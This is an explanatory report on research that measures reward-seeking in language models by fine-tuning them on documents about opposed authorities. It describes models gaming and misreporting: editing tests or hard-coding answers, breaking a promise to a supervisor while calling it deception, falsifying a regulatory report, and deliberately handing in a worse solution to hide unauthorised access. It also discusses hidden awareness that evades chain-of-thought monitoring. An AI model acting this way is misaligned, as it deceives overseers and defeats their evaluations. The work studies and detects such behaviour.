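A model might also follow the grader merely because it had read more about the grader. To prevent this, the researchers matched the amount of text about each authority to within about 500 tokens and kept the descriptions similar in length, structure and tone. Each copy read the documents about both of its authorities once.

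They expected any capable model to already have some idea of a user, a developer and a grader, since it deals with all three. They did not expect this for their control, EU law, because the law in the documents is invented.

### The contrastive gap

The gap can be a simple difference between two rates, as in the prompt experiments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, defines it this way.

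The full paper mainly uses log-odds instead, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Let *R*(G₊, D₋) be the rate of a style when the grader wants it and the opposing authority wants the alternative, and let *R*(G₋, D₊) be the rate when the wishes are swapped. The gap is:

Δ = logit *R*(G₊, D₋) − logit *R*(G₋, D₊), where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A rise from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does a rise from 95% to 98%. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would give infinite log-odds, so the researchers add one imaginary response of each kind. If *k* of *n* programs use a style, they take the rate to be (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

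Log-odds can make a small difference look large when a style is very rare. If one copy uses a style in 3 of 300 programs and the other in 1 of 300, the gap in log-odds is 0.70, although the copies differ by only two programs. If the rates were near 50%, the same gap would need a difference of about 17 percentage points.

The small invented model from the discussion of belief transfer shows what the gap measures. With *b* again for habit, and w_G and w_D for the weights of the grader's and the developer's wishes, the two copies have these log-odds of using comprehensions:

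- grader wants comprehensions, developer wants for-loops: *b* + w_G − w_D
- grader wants for-loops, developer wants comprehensions: *b* − w_G + w_D

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

Δ = 2(w_G − w_D)

The habit cancels out of the formula. The model's guess about the developer also drops out, provided that the model believes both sets of documents and remembers them while programming. Four of the imaginary models behaved identically when they learned only what the grader wanted, but their gaps now differ: +2 for the one that pleases only the grader, −2 and −4 for the two that please only the developer, and 0 for the one that pleases both equally.

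The gap depends on the difference between a model's weights for two authorities, so it can't show how large either weight is. A model with weights of 1 for the grader and 0 for the developer has a gap of 2, and so does a model with weights of 5 and 4, even though only the second gives the developer any weight. Testing all six pairs doesn't solve this, because adding 3 to the weight of every authority would leave all six gaps unchanged.

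A gap of zero is even harder to interpret. The model may be influenced by neither authority, or by both equally. It may not have learned the documents, or may not have recalled them while programming. An average gap can also be zero because the model favours the grader on one style and the other authority on a second, and the two gaps cancel.

The other pairs can help explain a gap of zero. Suppose a model gives the grader and the developer weights of 3 each and gives EU law no weight. The gap between grader and developer is 0, but each has a gap of 6 against EU law, which shows that the model learned something and acted on it. If every pair gives zero, the researcher can't tell whether the model favours none of the authorities or the method failed. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training many times before the results became reliable, and they warn that a null result on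 a new model could mean that the set-up needs more work.

### Finding preferences that researchers planted

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues needed to know in advance which authority each model served, so they reused the model organisms that had revealed belief transfer. To make these, they had placed gpt-oss-120b in simulated workspaces whose files described conflicting wishes of the grader, users and leadership, and told it to serve one of them. They kept the runs in which it did so, had the model rewrite its reasoning as though it simply wanted to please that authority, and trained a new copy on the rewritten runs.

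Before any contrastive SDF, each model was asked whom it tried to please. The grader-pleasing model named the grader 99% of the time, the leadership-pleasing model named leadership 94%, and the user-pleasing model named users 82%. On 54 new workspace tasks, each model did what its own authority wanted 67% to 72% of the time.

The researchers then applied contrastive SDF and gave the models four kinds of programming work: the short Python tasks they had used with the prompt method, longer exercises solved using files and tools, tasks that combined a program with a moral dilemma, and tasks that required the model to make a promise that would get in the way of its work.

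On the short tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three model organisms and all three styles. For example, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On the other three kinds of work, the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also favoured their own authorities, but the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users on average.

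Højmark and colleagues attribute this failure to the organism rather than the method. They argue that it had learned its loyalty least well of the three, and that OpenAI had trained the original gpt-oss-120b to put the company's policies above users' requests. The first point fits the model's descriptions of itself but not its behavior in the workspace tasks, where it followed its own authority 72% of the time, slightly more often than the other two organisms followed theirs.

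The original model's leanings are a better explanation. Even before the researchers trained it to please anyone, gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader over users on all four kinds of work. The training shifted the model towards users on all four, but not always far enough for the model to favour them. For example, if the grader's weight starts 1 above the users' weight and training raises the users' weight by 0.8, the grader's weight is still 0.2 higher, so the model still appears to favour the grader.

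The method therefore gives better evidence about how a model's behavior has changed than about which side a single model favors. It correctly detected that training had made a model favor users more, but someone who tested only the finished model might have concluded that it slightly favored the grader over users. The same caution applies to results for OpenAI's o3, because nobody knows which side it actually favors.

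Training on the documents also weakened the planted loyalties. After contrastive SDF, the organisms did what their own authorities wanted in only 37% to 46% of the workspace tasks, which was still about three times as often as they did what either of the other authorities wanted.

### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to make a model more reward-seeking, since predicting the grader helps it score well on almost any task. They tested four checkpoints of o3 that had no safety training, including the early and late ones from the prompt experiments. They fine-tuned each checkpoint 36 times separately, producing 144 models.

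The researchers used 14 evaluations. Four were the kinds of programming work they had given the model organisms. The other ten placed a short programming task inside an ethical conflict. In one, the model has to file an airline's safety report when every sensor reading is over the legal limit. In another, it picks settings for training its own replacement. The researchers included these ten because they thought ambiguous situations might make models think more about what a grader wants. They looked only at the style of the model's code, not at whether the model behaved well.

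Averaged over all 14 evaluations, the gap between the grader and each of the other authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints. The table shows the estimated probability that each gap grew.

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Programming with a promise | over 99.9% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
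| Programming with a moral dilemma | 17% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Longer exercises with tools | 66% | 81% | 60% |
| Average of all 14 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The growth was clear on the short tasks and the task with a promise, but uncertain on the longer exercises. In the moral dilemmas, the models probably shifted away from the grader and toward users. Of the 30 comparisons in the ten added evaluations, 20 had a probability above 95%.

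The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The probability that the gap grew was 62% for users against leadership, 84% for leadership against EU law and 98% for users against EU law. The last figure suggests that users did gain on EU law, but it doesn't measure the size of the gain, which was small.

If reinforcement learning had made o3 more responsive to anything it read about authorities, the gaps without the grader should have widened too. Either the grader's weight rose, or the weights of users, leadership and EU law all fell by about the same amount. The second would be a coincidence, and the invented EU law probably had little weight to lose.

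The probabilities account for chance variation in the models' responses but not in their training, since each result comes from a single trained copy. To check how much training varies, the researchers trained a smaller model five times on different samples of documents. The five copies used comprehensions between 82% and 86% of the time, a reassuringly narrow range. However, any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents, and the check used an earlier version of the training. The researchers also studied only one run of reinforcement learning, so the results can't show whether other models change in the same way.

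Højmark and colleagues considered other reasons for the growth, such as longer reasoning and better recall of the documents, and concluded that none could explain all of it.

In one published response, the late checkpoint had learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks and leadership preferred double ones. It reasoned that it had to produce code that "would score well in RLVR code graders" (the graders used in reinforcement learning), and then used single quotation marks throughout. Because it never mentioned leadership, the response shows the model acting on what it thinks the grader rewards, but does not show that it weighed both authorities and chose the grader.

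### Breaking a promise

Preferring single quotation marks is harmless. To test whether beliefs about the grader also affect honesty, Højmark and colleagues wrote new documents about situations in which a rule prevents an AI system from finishing its task. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while leadership wants the task finished.

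The model then had to write a program that it could finish only with a certain file-editing tool. To get the access rights it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It could keep the promise and admit that it couldn't do the task, or break the promise and finish. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, with about 300 attempts per condition.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
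|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the log-odds are ln(0.87 / 0.13) = 1.90 in the first condition and ln(0.09 / 0.91) = −2.31 in the second, a gap of 4.2. For the early checkpoint, they are −0.41 and −1.15, a gap of about 0.75. Swapping the two authorities' wishes therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and about 2 in the early one. Since the gap is twice the difference between the weights, the grader's weight exceeded leadership's by about 2.1 in the late checkpoint and 0.4 in the early one.

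Honesty isn't a neutral choice the way quotation marks are, and neither was stopping in Milgram's Experiment 15. But unlike Milgram, Højmark and colleagues swapped which authority wanted which behavior, so a fixed preference for honesty or for finishing the task cancels out of the gap.

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty (9% against 24%). In that condition, it also believed that leadership wanted the task finished, and it still did what the grader rewarded, so the result doesn't mean that it cared more about keeping promises. Someone who saw only this condition would think that further training had made the model more trustworthy.

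### Why promise-breaking fell below the starting rate

After reading documents that described a grader that rewarded finishing at all costs, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, about as often as before it had read any documents. Only the documents that described a grader that rewarded honesty made a large difference. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the starting rate, even the set about the grader that rewarded finishing.

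Højmark and colleagues suspect that this happened because both sets discuss honesty and promises at length. Reading thousands of documents on the subject may have made the models more likely to think about honesty, whoever was supposed to want it. If this lowers the log-odds of breaking a promise by an amount *c* in both copies, the log-odds become:

- grader rewards finishing: *b* − *c* + w_G − w_D
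- grader rewards honesty: *b* − *c* − w_G + w_D

If the push towards honesty is equally strong in the two copies, it lowers both rates by the same amount, so the difference is still 2(w_G − w_D). A comparison with the untrained model would therefore wrongly suggest that the early checkpoint went against a grader that favored finishing the task, even though the checkpoint broke more promises with that grader than with the other one.

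In the late checkpoint, the model's belief that the grader rewarded finishing seems to have been strong enough to offset the push towards honesty. Its training had rewarded finished programs, so the model may also have assumed from the start that graders reward them, in which case it would have learned little from the documents.

One response from the late checkpoint shows how the model used the documents. The model recalled a passage in which leadership treated any lie as "a categorical quality failure", and considered whether it was being tested on that. It then reasoned that the grader would test the code and that the tests would fail if it stopped, so it should finish. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and went ahead. The researchers chose this response because it was unusually clear.

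The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators. Beliefs about the grader made a small difference to the early checkpoint and a large one to the late checkpoint. The second test is useful because the promise-breaking task closely resembles the situations in the documents, so a model might have learned how to behave in such situations without acquiring a more general belief about graders.

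### Models that learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that they had not trained themselves. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on programming tasks that rewarded solutions for passing a set of tests. Both models learned to cheat by editing the tests. This is called reward hacking, and it doesn't always involve reward-seeking. A model might edit test files out of habit, without any idea of what a grader is or what it rewards, and a reward-seeking model might never cheat if it expects honest work to score well.

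If the two models had learned only a habit of editing tests, documents about a grader's preferences on comprehensions should have affected them no more than they affected the original models. The table shows how much the models' use of comprehensions favoured the grader on the short tasks.

| Model | Average gap over all three other authorities | Gap over users |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 33 points | 29 points |
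| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat | 86 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5, original | 2 points | 0 points |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to cheat | 15 points | 7 points |

Both gaps grew, and the other two styles followed the same trend. Redwood had noticed that its gpt-oss model learned reward-seeking faster than its Kimi model did, and that the gpt-oss model wrote about it more openly, which matches the difference in the gaps. Two models are too few for this agreement to be strong evidence, but Redwood formed its impression independently.

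The documents never mentioned editing tests, so Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. The results support this for gpt-oss-120b, where the change was very large. However, every gap they report for the cheating models compares the grader with another authority. These gaps can't rule out that the models simply became more responsive to authorities in general, as comparisons without the grader did for o3.

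The pattern was less consistent for Kimi K2.5 on the task with a promise, where some gaps were small or favoured the other authority. Kimi almost never wrote defensive code in that task, whichever authority wanted it, so a few programs can change the log-odds a lot and these results are very uncertain.

The researchers also checked that the models still cheated after reading the documents. They used programming problems with one test that no honest solution could pass. The gpt-oss cheater got this test to pass 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original model after reading the same documents. It mostly cheated by writing code that returned the special answer the test required. It edited the test file, the trick Redwood's training had taught it, in only 2% of cases, no more often than the original did. The model therefore still tended to cheat after it had largely stopped using that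 trick, which the documents may have helped to suppress.

### Newer models and later work

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the checkpoints were more than a year old when the study appeared in July 2026. gpt-oss-120b dates from August 2025 and Kimi K2.5 from January 2026. Højmark and colleagues tried the prompt method on the newer gpt-5.5, but their contrastive SDF results cover only the three older models.

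OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on "verbalized metagaming", which is metagaming that the model puts into words, for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. This measure differs from the contrastive gap because a model can write about its grader and then ignore what the grader wants, or follow the grader without writing about it.

Højmark and colleagues have published their training documents, so other researchers can repeat the experiments or try them on newer models. In replies to their LessWrong post, they suggested that the method could also test for sycophancy, or for a secret loyalty to some person or group. Either test would need a new set of opposed wishes. To look for a secret loyalty to a particular person, for instance, a researcher could teach one copy of a model that that person likes for-loops and users like comprehensions, and teach the other copy the reverse.

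One reader questioned whether the o3 results would hold after safety training, which ought to strengthen a model's attachment to what its developer wants. The same reader pointed to some evidence that they would, since the unmodified gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader even though OpenAI had given it safety training before releasing it.

*11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking*, a list of questions from the same project, proposes a way to find out which kinds of training cause the problem. It discusses inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that an exploit is allowed, so that using it doesn't teach the model to go against their wishes. It predicts that this would slow the growth of reward-seeking without stopping it. If the model had not noticed any conflict between the grader and the developer, the instruction might even speed up the growth by drawing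 attention to such a conflict. Researchers could test both predictions by training a model with and without the instruction and measuring the contrastive gap at several checkpoints.

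## Do the human designs carry over to models whose beliefs are set by fine-tuning?

Swapping what two authorities want can show which one a person follows, but only if the people in the two groups are alike, believe what the researcher says about both authorities, and remember both wishes when they act. The researcher also needs a way to find out whether they suspect a trick. Language models meet the first condition better than people do, at least to begin with, but they often do worse on the others.

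### Copies instead of random groups

Random assignment makes groups of people alike only on average. With ten students in each of Orne and Scheibe's groups, one unusually nervous student could have shifted the result. Putting the same person through both conditions avoids differences between groups, but that person will remember the first condition during the second. Researchers can copy a model exactly, so both copies start with the same internal numbers and what one copy reads doesn't affect the other.

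The match lasts only until fine-tuning begins. Contrastive SDF produces two new models, but the researchers want to draw conclusions about the original, and the training can change a model considerably. The model organisms followed their own authority in about 70% of the workspace tasks before contrastive SDF, and in only 37% to 46% afterwards.

Only some of that lost loyalty shifted to the other authorities. Before contrastive SDF, between 83% and 98% of each organism's actions matched what at least one authority wanted. Afterwards, Højmark and colleagues report, each organism followed its own authority about three times as often as either of the other two, which implies that only about 62% to 77% of its actions matched any authority's wishes. The training seems to have weakened the organisms' tendency to follow authorities in general, as well as their tendency to favor one.

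A general weakening shouldn't reverse the contrastive gap. If fine-tuning halves the weight of every authority, the gap halves too but still favours the same side. Comparisons between checkpoints are more vulnerable. If fine-tuning weakened these weights more in the early o3 checkpoint than in the late one, the gap would grow between checkpoints even though reinforcement learning hadn't changed any authority's weight. The comparisons without the grader might not reveal this, because if users, leadership and EU law have similar weights, the gaps between them are close to zero and would stay so even if doubled. The before-and-after workspace test could have helped, but the researchers report it only for the organisms.

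Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the original and fine-tuned models on a wide range of unrelated prompts. They still have some confidence in the method, partly because it detected what they already knew about the organisms and the cheating models, and partly because the documents describe only what authorities want, not how models behave.

At least one document breaks that rule. In the staff meeting transcript about double quotation marks, a speaker says that 94% of the code OpenAI's models write already complies with leadership's rule. A model trained on this may use double quotation marks because it has learned that OpenAI's models do. The same speaker says that OpenAI designed its training and evaluation to encourage double quotation marks, which suggests that the grader favours them too. The transcript is one of about 4,600 documents on the subject, but the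 researchers picked it at random as a sample. Both statements would push a model towards leadership's preference, so they can't explain why o3 sided with the grader.

### Are these the authorities the model knows?

Milgram's participants could see the man who gave the orders. A model fine-tuned on synthetic documents has to connect the authorities described in them with the ones it deals with, and the connection is closer for some authorities than for others.

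The documents about users describe the worldwide community of programmers who use AI assistants. A model may defer strongly to the person who asked it for a program but give very little weight to what programmers in general prefer. The contrastive gap would then understate how much it defers to its actual user. The documents about the grader describe an automated OpenAI system that scores code during reinforcement learning, which is close to what actually scored o3.

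Højmark and colleagues expect models to form clearer ideas of their user, developer and grader as they improve. They also concede that extensive reinforcement learning might leave a model with concepts that ordinary documents can't describe well. A poor match between the documents and the model's concepts could explain why the grader beats users at a single checkpoint. It could explain the growth between checkpoints only if training also made the grader in the documents easier to recognise, which is possible, since a model is graded constantly during reinforcement learning.

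The mismatch is obvious for Kimi K2.5, because OpenAI's leadership doesn't run the company that built it. The researchers therefore put little weight on which authority Kimi favoured and relied on the difference between the original Kimi and the version that had learned to cheat.

### Do models learn both sides?

After training each model on two opposed sets of documents, the researchers asked it directly which authority preferred comprehensions and which preferred for-loops. The models usually answered correctly about their own authority, but some did badly on its rival. For the three worst cases, the researchers went back to the same starting models and trained them on only the rival's documents.

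| Model | Authority in the question | Correct after both sets of documents | Correct after that authority's documents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership-pleasing organism | EU law | 27% | 100% |
| Grader-pleasing organism | leadership | 53% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat | users | 71% | 99% |

The 99% excludes 23 of the 96 answers because the cheating model gave no preference in them. It had typically tried to look up the answer in a code repository, on the web or in another source that didn't exist.

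Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had learned both preferences, and that loyalty to one authority interfered with their answers about the other. The retraining alone doesn't establish this. It shows that the documents can teach the preference, but the second set of documents may have stopped the models from learning it at all.

A closer look at the worst case gives better evidence. The researchers sorted 312 new answers about EU law from the leadership-pleasing organism, which had read that EU law favoured comprehensions and leadership favoured for-loops. The organism answered correctly 31% of the time. In another 18%, it recalled both preferences but gave leadership's, reasoning about what leadership would want. In 5%, it recalled both but chose for-loops on their merits. So the correct preference was available to the model in just over half of its answers.

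The most common mistake, in 33% of answers, was to say that EU law favored for-loops, when it was leadership that wanted them. This looks like the belief transfer that opposed documents were supposed to prevent.

This error probably does little harm to the measurement. The organism serves leadership and stated leadership's preference correctly 99% of the time, so being wrong about EU law shouldn't much affect its programs. A model that serves the developer could distort the measurement if it mistook the grader's wish for the developer's. Each organism recalled its own authority's preferences best, with average accuracy between 93% and 97%, so the organisms mostly avoided that error.

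When asked, the o3 checkpoints also recalled both sides' preferences. Their recall of the grader's preference was close to perfect throughout training, and their recall of the opposing authority's was high, with no steady trend. These results don't show whether the checkpoints remembered both preferences while writing a program.

### Remembering only the grader

A participant who hears two experimenters argue is unlikely to forget that they disagree. In contrastive SDF, the task doesn't mention the disagreement, so the model has to recall it. Højmark and colleagues counted how often the o3 checkpoints mentioned each authority's preference in their written reasoning during the four original kinds of programming work. Almost all mentions were of the grader, and mentions of users, leadership and EU law were near zero.

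If the model recalls only the grader's wish, the situation is the same as in the experiment with one authority, and belief transfer can happen again. The table shows how often a hypothetical model would write comprehensions if its only goal were to please the developer, with a weight of 1, and it assumed that the developer agrees with the grader unless it recalled otherwise.

| What the model remembers | Grader wants comprehensions, developer wants for-loops | Grader wants for-loops, developer wants comprehensions | Gap in points |
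|---|---|---|---|
| Both wishes | 27% | 73% | −46 |
| Only the grader's wish | 73% | 27% | +46 |
| Only the grader's in nine responses out of ten, both in the tenth | 68% | 32% | about +37 |

In the last row, a model that cares about nobody but the developer looks like a clear case of reward-seeking.

It is hard to say how much of o3's gap could arise in this way. A model can be influenced by something it doesn't write down, so leadership's wish may have affected the code without appearing in the reasoning. The leadership-pleasing organism sided with leadership against the grader on all four kinds of work, which shows that opposed documents can overcome belief transfer. However, its training had taught it to think about leadership first. One of its responses begins, "I'm thinking about what Sam Altman and the board at OpenAI expect". The o3 checkpoints had no such habit, so the organism's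 success doesn't show that the checkpoints remembered both sides.

The authority a model thinks about may be a sign of its loyalty. A model that wanted above all to please its developer would presumably think about the developer now and then, and o3 rarely did. The pure developer-pleaser in the table is therefore unlikely to describe o3, but belief transfer could still explain part of its gap on coding style. Belief transfer explains the broken promises less well. In the published response, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership condemned lying and broke its promise anyway, though this is only one response, which the researchers chose for its clarity.

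The gap may also have grown during training because the model got better at remembering the documents. The late checkpoint mentioned them more often than the early one, even when the two reasoned at similar length. In the longest fifth of responses to the ten added evaluations, mentions rose from about 1% to 11%. If a model acts on the documents only when it remembers them, better memory would widen the gap without any change in loyalty. Since nearly all the memories are of the grader, the comparisons without the grader would stay flat, as they mostly did.

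To test whether better memory explained the growing gap, Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison using only responses that recalled the documents correctly. The estimated probability that the average gap had grown was still at least 99.7% for every comparison with the grader, and 60% to 89% for the other comparisons. They conclude that better memory explains only part of the growth.

A response passes the filter if it attributes one preference correctly and none incorrectly, so "the grader likes single quotation marks" is enough, even with no mention of leadership. o3 rarely mentioned anyone but the grader, so most of the responses that passed probably recalled only the grader. The filter therefore helps with the objection about memory but does little about belief transfer.

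It also removed at least 98.9% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of the ten added evaluations, and all of them on several. The averages for the grader use seven or eight of the 14 evaluations. The few early responses that mention the documents may also be unusual in other ways, just as participants who guess a study's hypothesis may differ from those who don't.

### Looking for doubt

Orne found that participants had reasons to hide their suspicions in an interview, and that the questions themselves could make them suspicious. Reading a model's chain of thought avoids the second problem because nobody asks the model about its suspicions.

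Højmark and colleagues had small models score each of about 80,000 responses for signs that its author thought the information was planted. A stronger model rechecked every response that scored above zero, and the researchers read the ones it flagged.

| Models | Responses searched | Flagged by the small models | Flagged again by the stronger model | Doubt confirmed by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
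| Model organisms | about 33,000 | 1,188 | 40 | 0 |
| o3 checkpoints | about 21,000 | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| Cheating models | about 26,000 | 241 | 19 | 1 |

The only confirmed case was the response that raised the possibility of a red herring, and even that model later wrote as if the grader's preference were real.

These numbers are less reassuring than they look. A response that never mentions the grader's preference can't express doubt about it, so the total should include only responses that mention the documents, which number far fewer than 80,000 for some tasks. The search also left out the ten added evaluations, whose ambiguous situations seem most likely to raise suspicion, and the researchers didn't check how much doubt the automated scoring had missed.

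Asking a model directly reveals more but brings back Orne's second problem. Smith and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro some prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and asked what job their writer most likely had. This resembles Orne's method of describing an experiment to people who weren't taking part. Gemini often answered that the writer was an AI safety researcher or AI engineer, but rarely said so about prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues point out that a model may not think about whether a situation is realistic until someone asks.

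Some awareness may never appear in the written reasoning. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers who rely on the chain of thought to identify deception will count every unspoken case as harmless. Researchers who rely on it to identify doubt would likewise miss any doubt left unspoken.

The unspoken grader awareness that Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.8 gives some reason to take this seriously. Højmark and colleagues summarise further evidence from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Claude Fable 5's internal representations differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. This difference grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders.

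Another of the cards describes a model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Orne's participants kept quiet to avoid spoiling the session, but this model was hiding its access to the answers.

These findings show that a search of written reasoning can miss awareness, but they don't show that o3 was aware of anything. None of them is about o3 or planted beliefs.

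If o3 had hidden doubts, they probably made it look less reward-seeking. A model that disbelieved the documents might ignore them, which would shrink the gap towards zero, and one that recognised a test of loyalty might side with leadership to look good. Hidden doubts could have produced the observed result only if o3 mainly doubted the documents about the grader's rivals, or if it guessed that the researchers hoped to catch it following the grader and obliged them, like one of Orne's helpful participants. Hidden doubt is therefore a bigger problem when this method is used to declare a model safe than when it is used to show that a model seeks reward.

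### Other explanations for the growing gap

Højmark and colleagues consider several simpler explanations for the growth in o3's gap, and most look unlikely. The gap still grew when they compared responses of similar length, when they put garbled responses back in, and when they measured it in percentage points instead of log-odds.

Believability is harder to dismiss. After a lot of reinforcement learning, a model might find it natural that a grader checks quotation marks but absurd that a chief executive cares about them, and so believe one set of documents more firmly than the other. The researchers write that differences between documents can't explain changes between checkpoints, presumably because every checkpoint was trained on the same documents. But two checkpoints can react differently to the same text, so believability could still explain some of those changes.

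To look for such a change, they showed the early and late checkpoints 300 documents about each authority and asked for a realism score from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's scores were about 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, and the drop was not clearly larger for the grader's rivals. They call this weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document in its prompt may not match how readily it would come to believe it through training.

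The most serious remaining explanation is that graders are more closely related to programming than leadership or users are. As o3 became a better programmer, it may have thought harder about what code needs, which may have led it to think about tests and graders. This would also explain why its reasoning hardly mentioned anyone else.

Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, which is even closer to programming, but they haven't run the comparison. If the late checkpoint still favoured the grader, closeness to programming couldn't easily explain the gap. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because a model might follow PEP 8 as an expert source on good Python, regardless of its attitude to graders. The real guide also presumably appears many times in the model's training data, so the model might not believe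 invented claims about it.

The researchers' answer so far is that the gap also grew on most of the ten added evaluations, which don't resemble routine software work. This helps only a little, because those evaluations still ask for Python code and the researchers measured only its style. A model that associates Python with graders could do so just as easily when the program files an airline's safety report. The separate test in which the model can falsify a report to regulators is better evidence, because it found a change in honesty rather than coding style.

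### Does the grader reveal what the developer wants?

Opposed documents prevent belief transfer only if the model takes the developer's statements at face value. Because the developer builds the grader and decides what it rewards, a model could treat the grader as better evidence of what the developer really wants than the developer's statements. Employees often make a similar judgement when their company praises careful work but pays bonuses for speed. Similarly, participants in Milgram's experiment who thought the learner was safe trusted the experimenter's calm more than the learner's screams.

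This argument is an original one and not Højmark and colleagues', and their experiments don't test it. It needs only a small change to the invented model of belief transfer. Suppose that the developer says it wants *d*, the grader rewards *g*, and the model takes the developer's real wish to be:

*d* + t_D·*g*

t_D is the share of the grader's preference that the model attributes to the developer. At 0, the model believes the developer's statement. At 1, it gives the statement and the grader equal weight, and above 1, it gives the grader more weight.

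Contrastive documents always make *d* the opposite of *g*. When the grader wants comprehensions (+1), the developer says it wants for-loops (−1), and the model takes the real wish to be −1 + t_D. When the researchers swap the preferences, it takes the real wish to be 1 − t_D. For a model that cares only about the developer, with weight w_D, the contrastive gap is therefore:

Δ = w_D(−1 + t_D) − w_D(1 − t_D) = −2w_D(1 − t_D)

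The gap favours the developer when t_D is below 1 and the grader when it is above 1.

| Model | w_G | w_D | t_D | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases only the grader | 1 | 0 | any value | +2 |
| Pleases only the developer, believes its statements | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Pleases only the developer, trusts statement and grader equally | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pleases only the developer, trusts the grader twice as much | 0 | 1 | 2 | +2 |

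The first and last models write the same programs, although one cares only about the grader and the other only about the developer.

The same idea can reproduce the pattern in o3. If a model gives weight to both the grader and the developer, the grader's total influence is w_G + t_D·w_D. Reinforcement learning might raise w_G, as Højmark and colleagues suspect, or it might instead raise t_D by teaching the model that the grader is a reliable guide to what its developer wants. Either change would widen the grader's gaps over users, leadership and EU law by the same amount and leave the gaps between those three unchanged. For example, if the model gives weight only to the developer (w_G is 0 and w_D is 1) and t_D rises from 1.2 to 2, the gap between grader and leadership grows from 0.4 to 2.

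Only strong scepticism would push t_D above 1 on something like quotation marks. In the staff meeting transcript, speakers say that OpenAI enforces leadership's preference with automatic checks and considers it in promotions. It would be very strange for a company to do all this while secretly wanting single quotation marks. A hidden preference is more plausible for the documents on honesty, since organisations sometimes demand honesty but reward results.

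Even there, the published reasoning doesn't fit the idea well. Before the late checkpoint broke its promise, its reasoning considered whether the grader would pass its work. The reasoning didn't include a claim that leadership would secretly approve, and it described the plan as deception. The leadership-pleasing organism also followed leadership's stated wishes over the grader's, but it had learned to do so from files that stated those wishes outright. It may have learned to take statements at face value, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what o3 would infer.

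A developer-pleaser that relies on the grader would still count as reward-seeking under Højmark and colleagues' definition, because its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. But it wouldn't be knowingly defying its developer. If it learned that the grader was faulty, it would have a reason to stop following the grader, while a model that cared about the grader for its own sake would keep following it.
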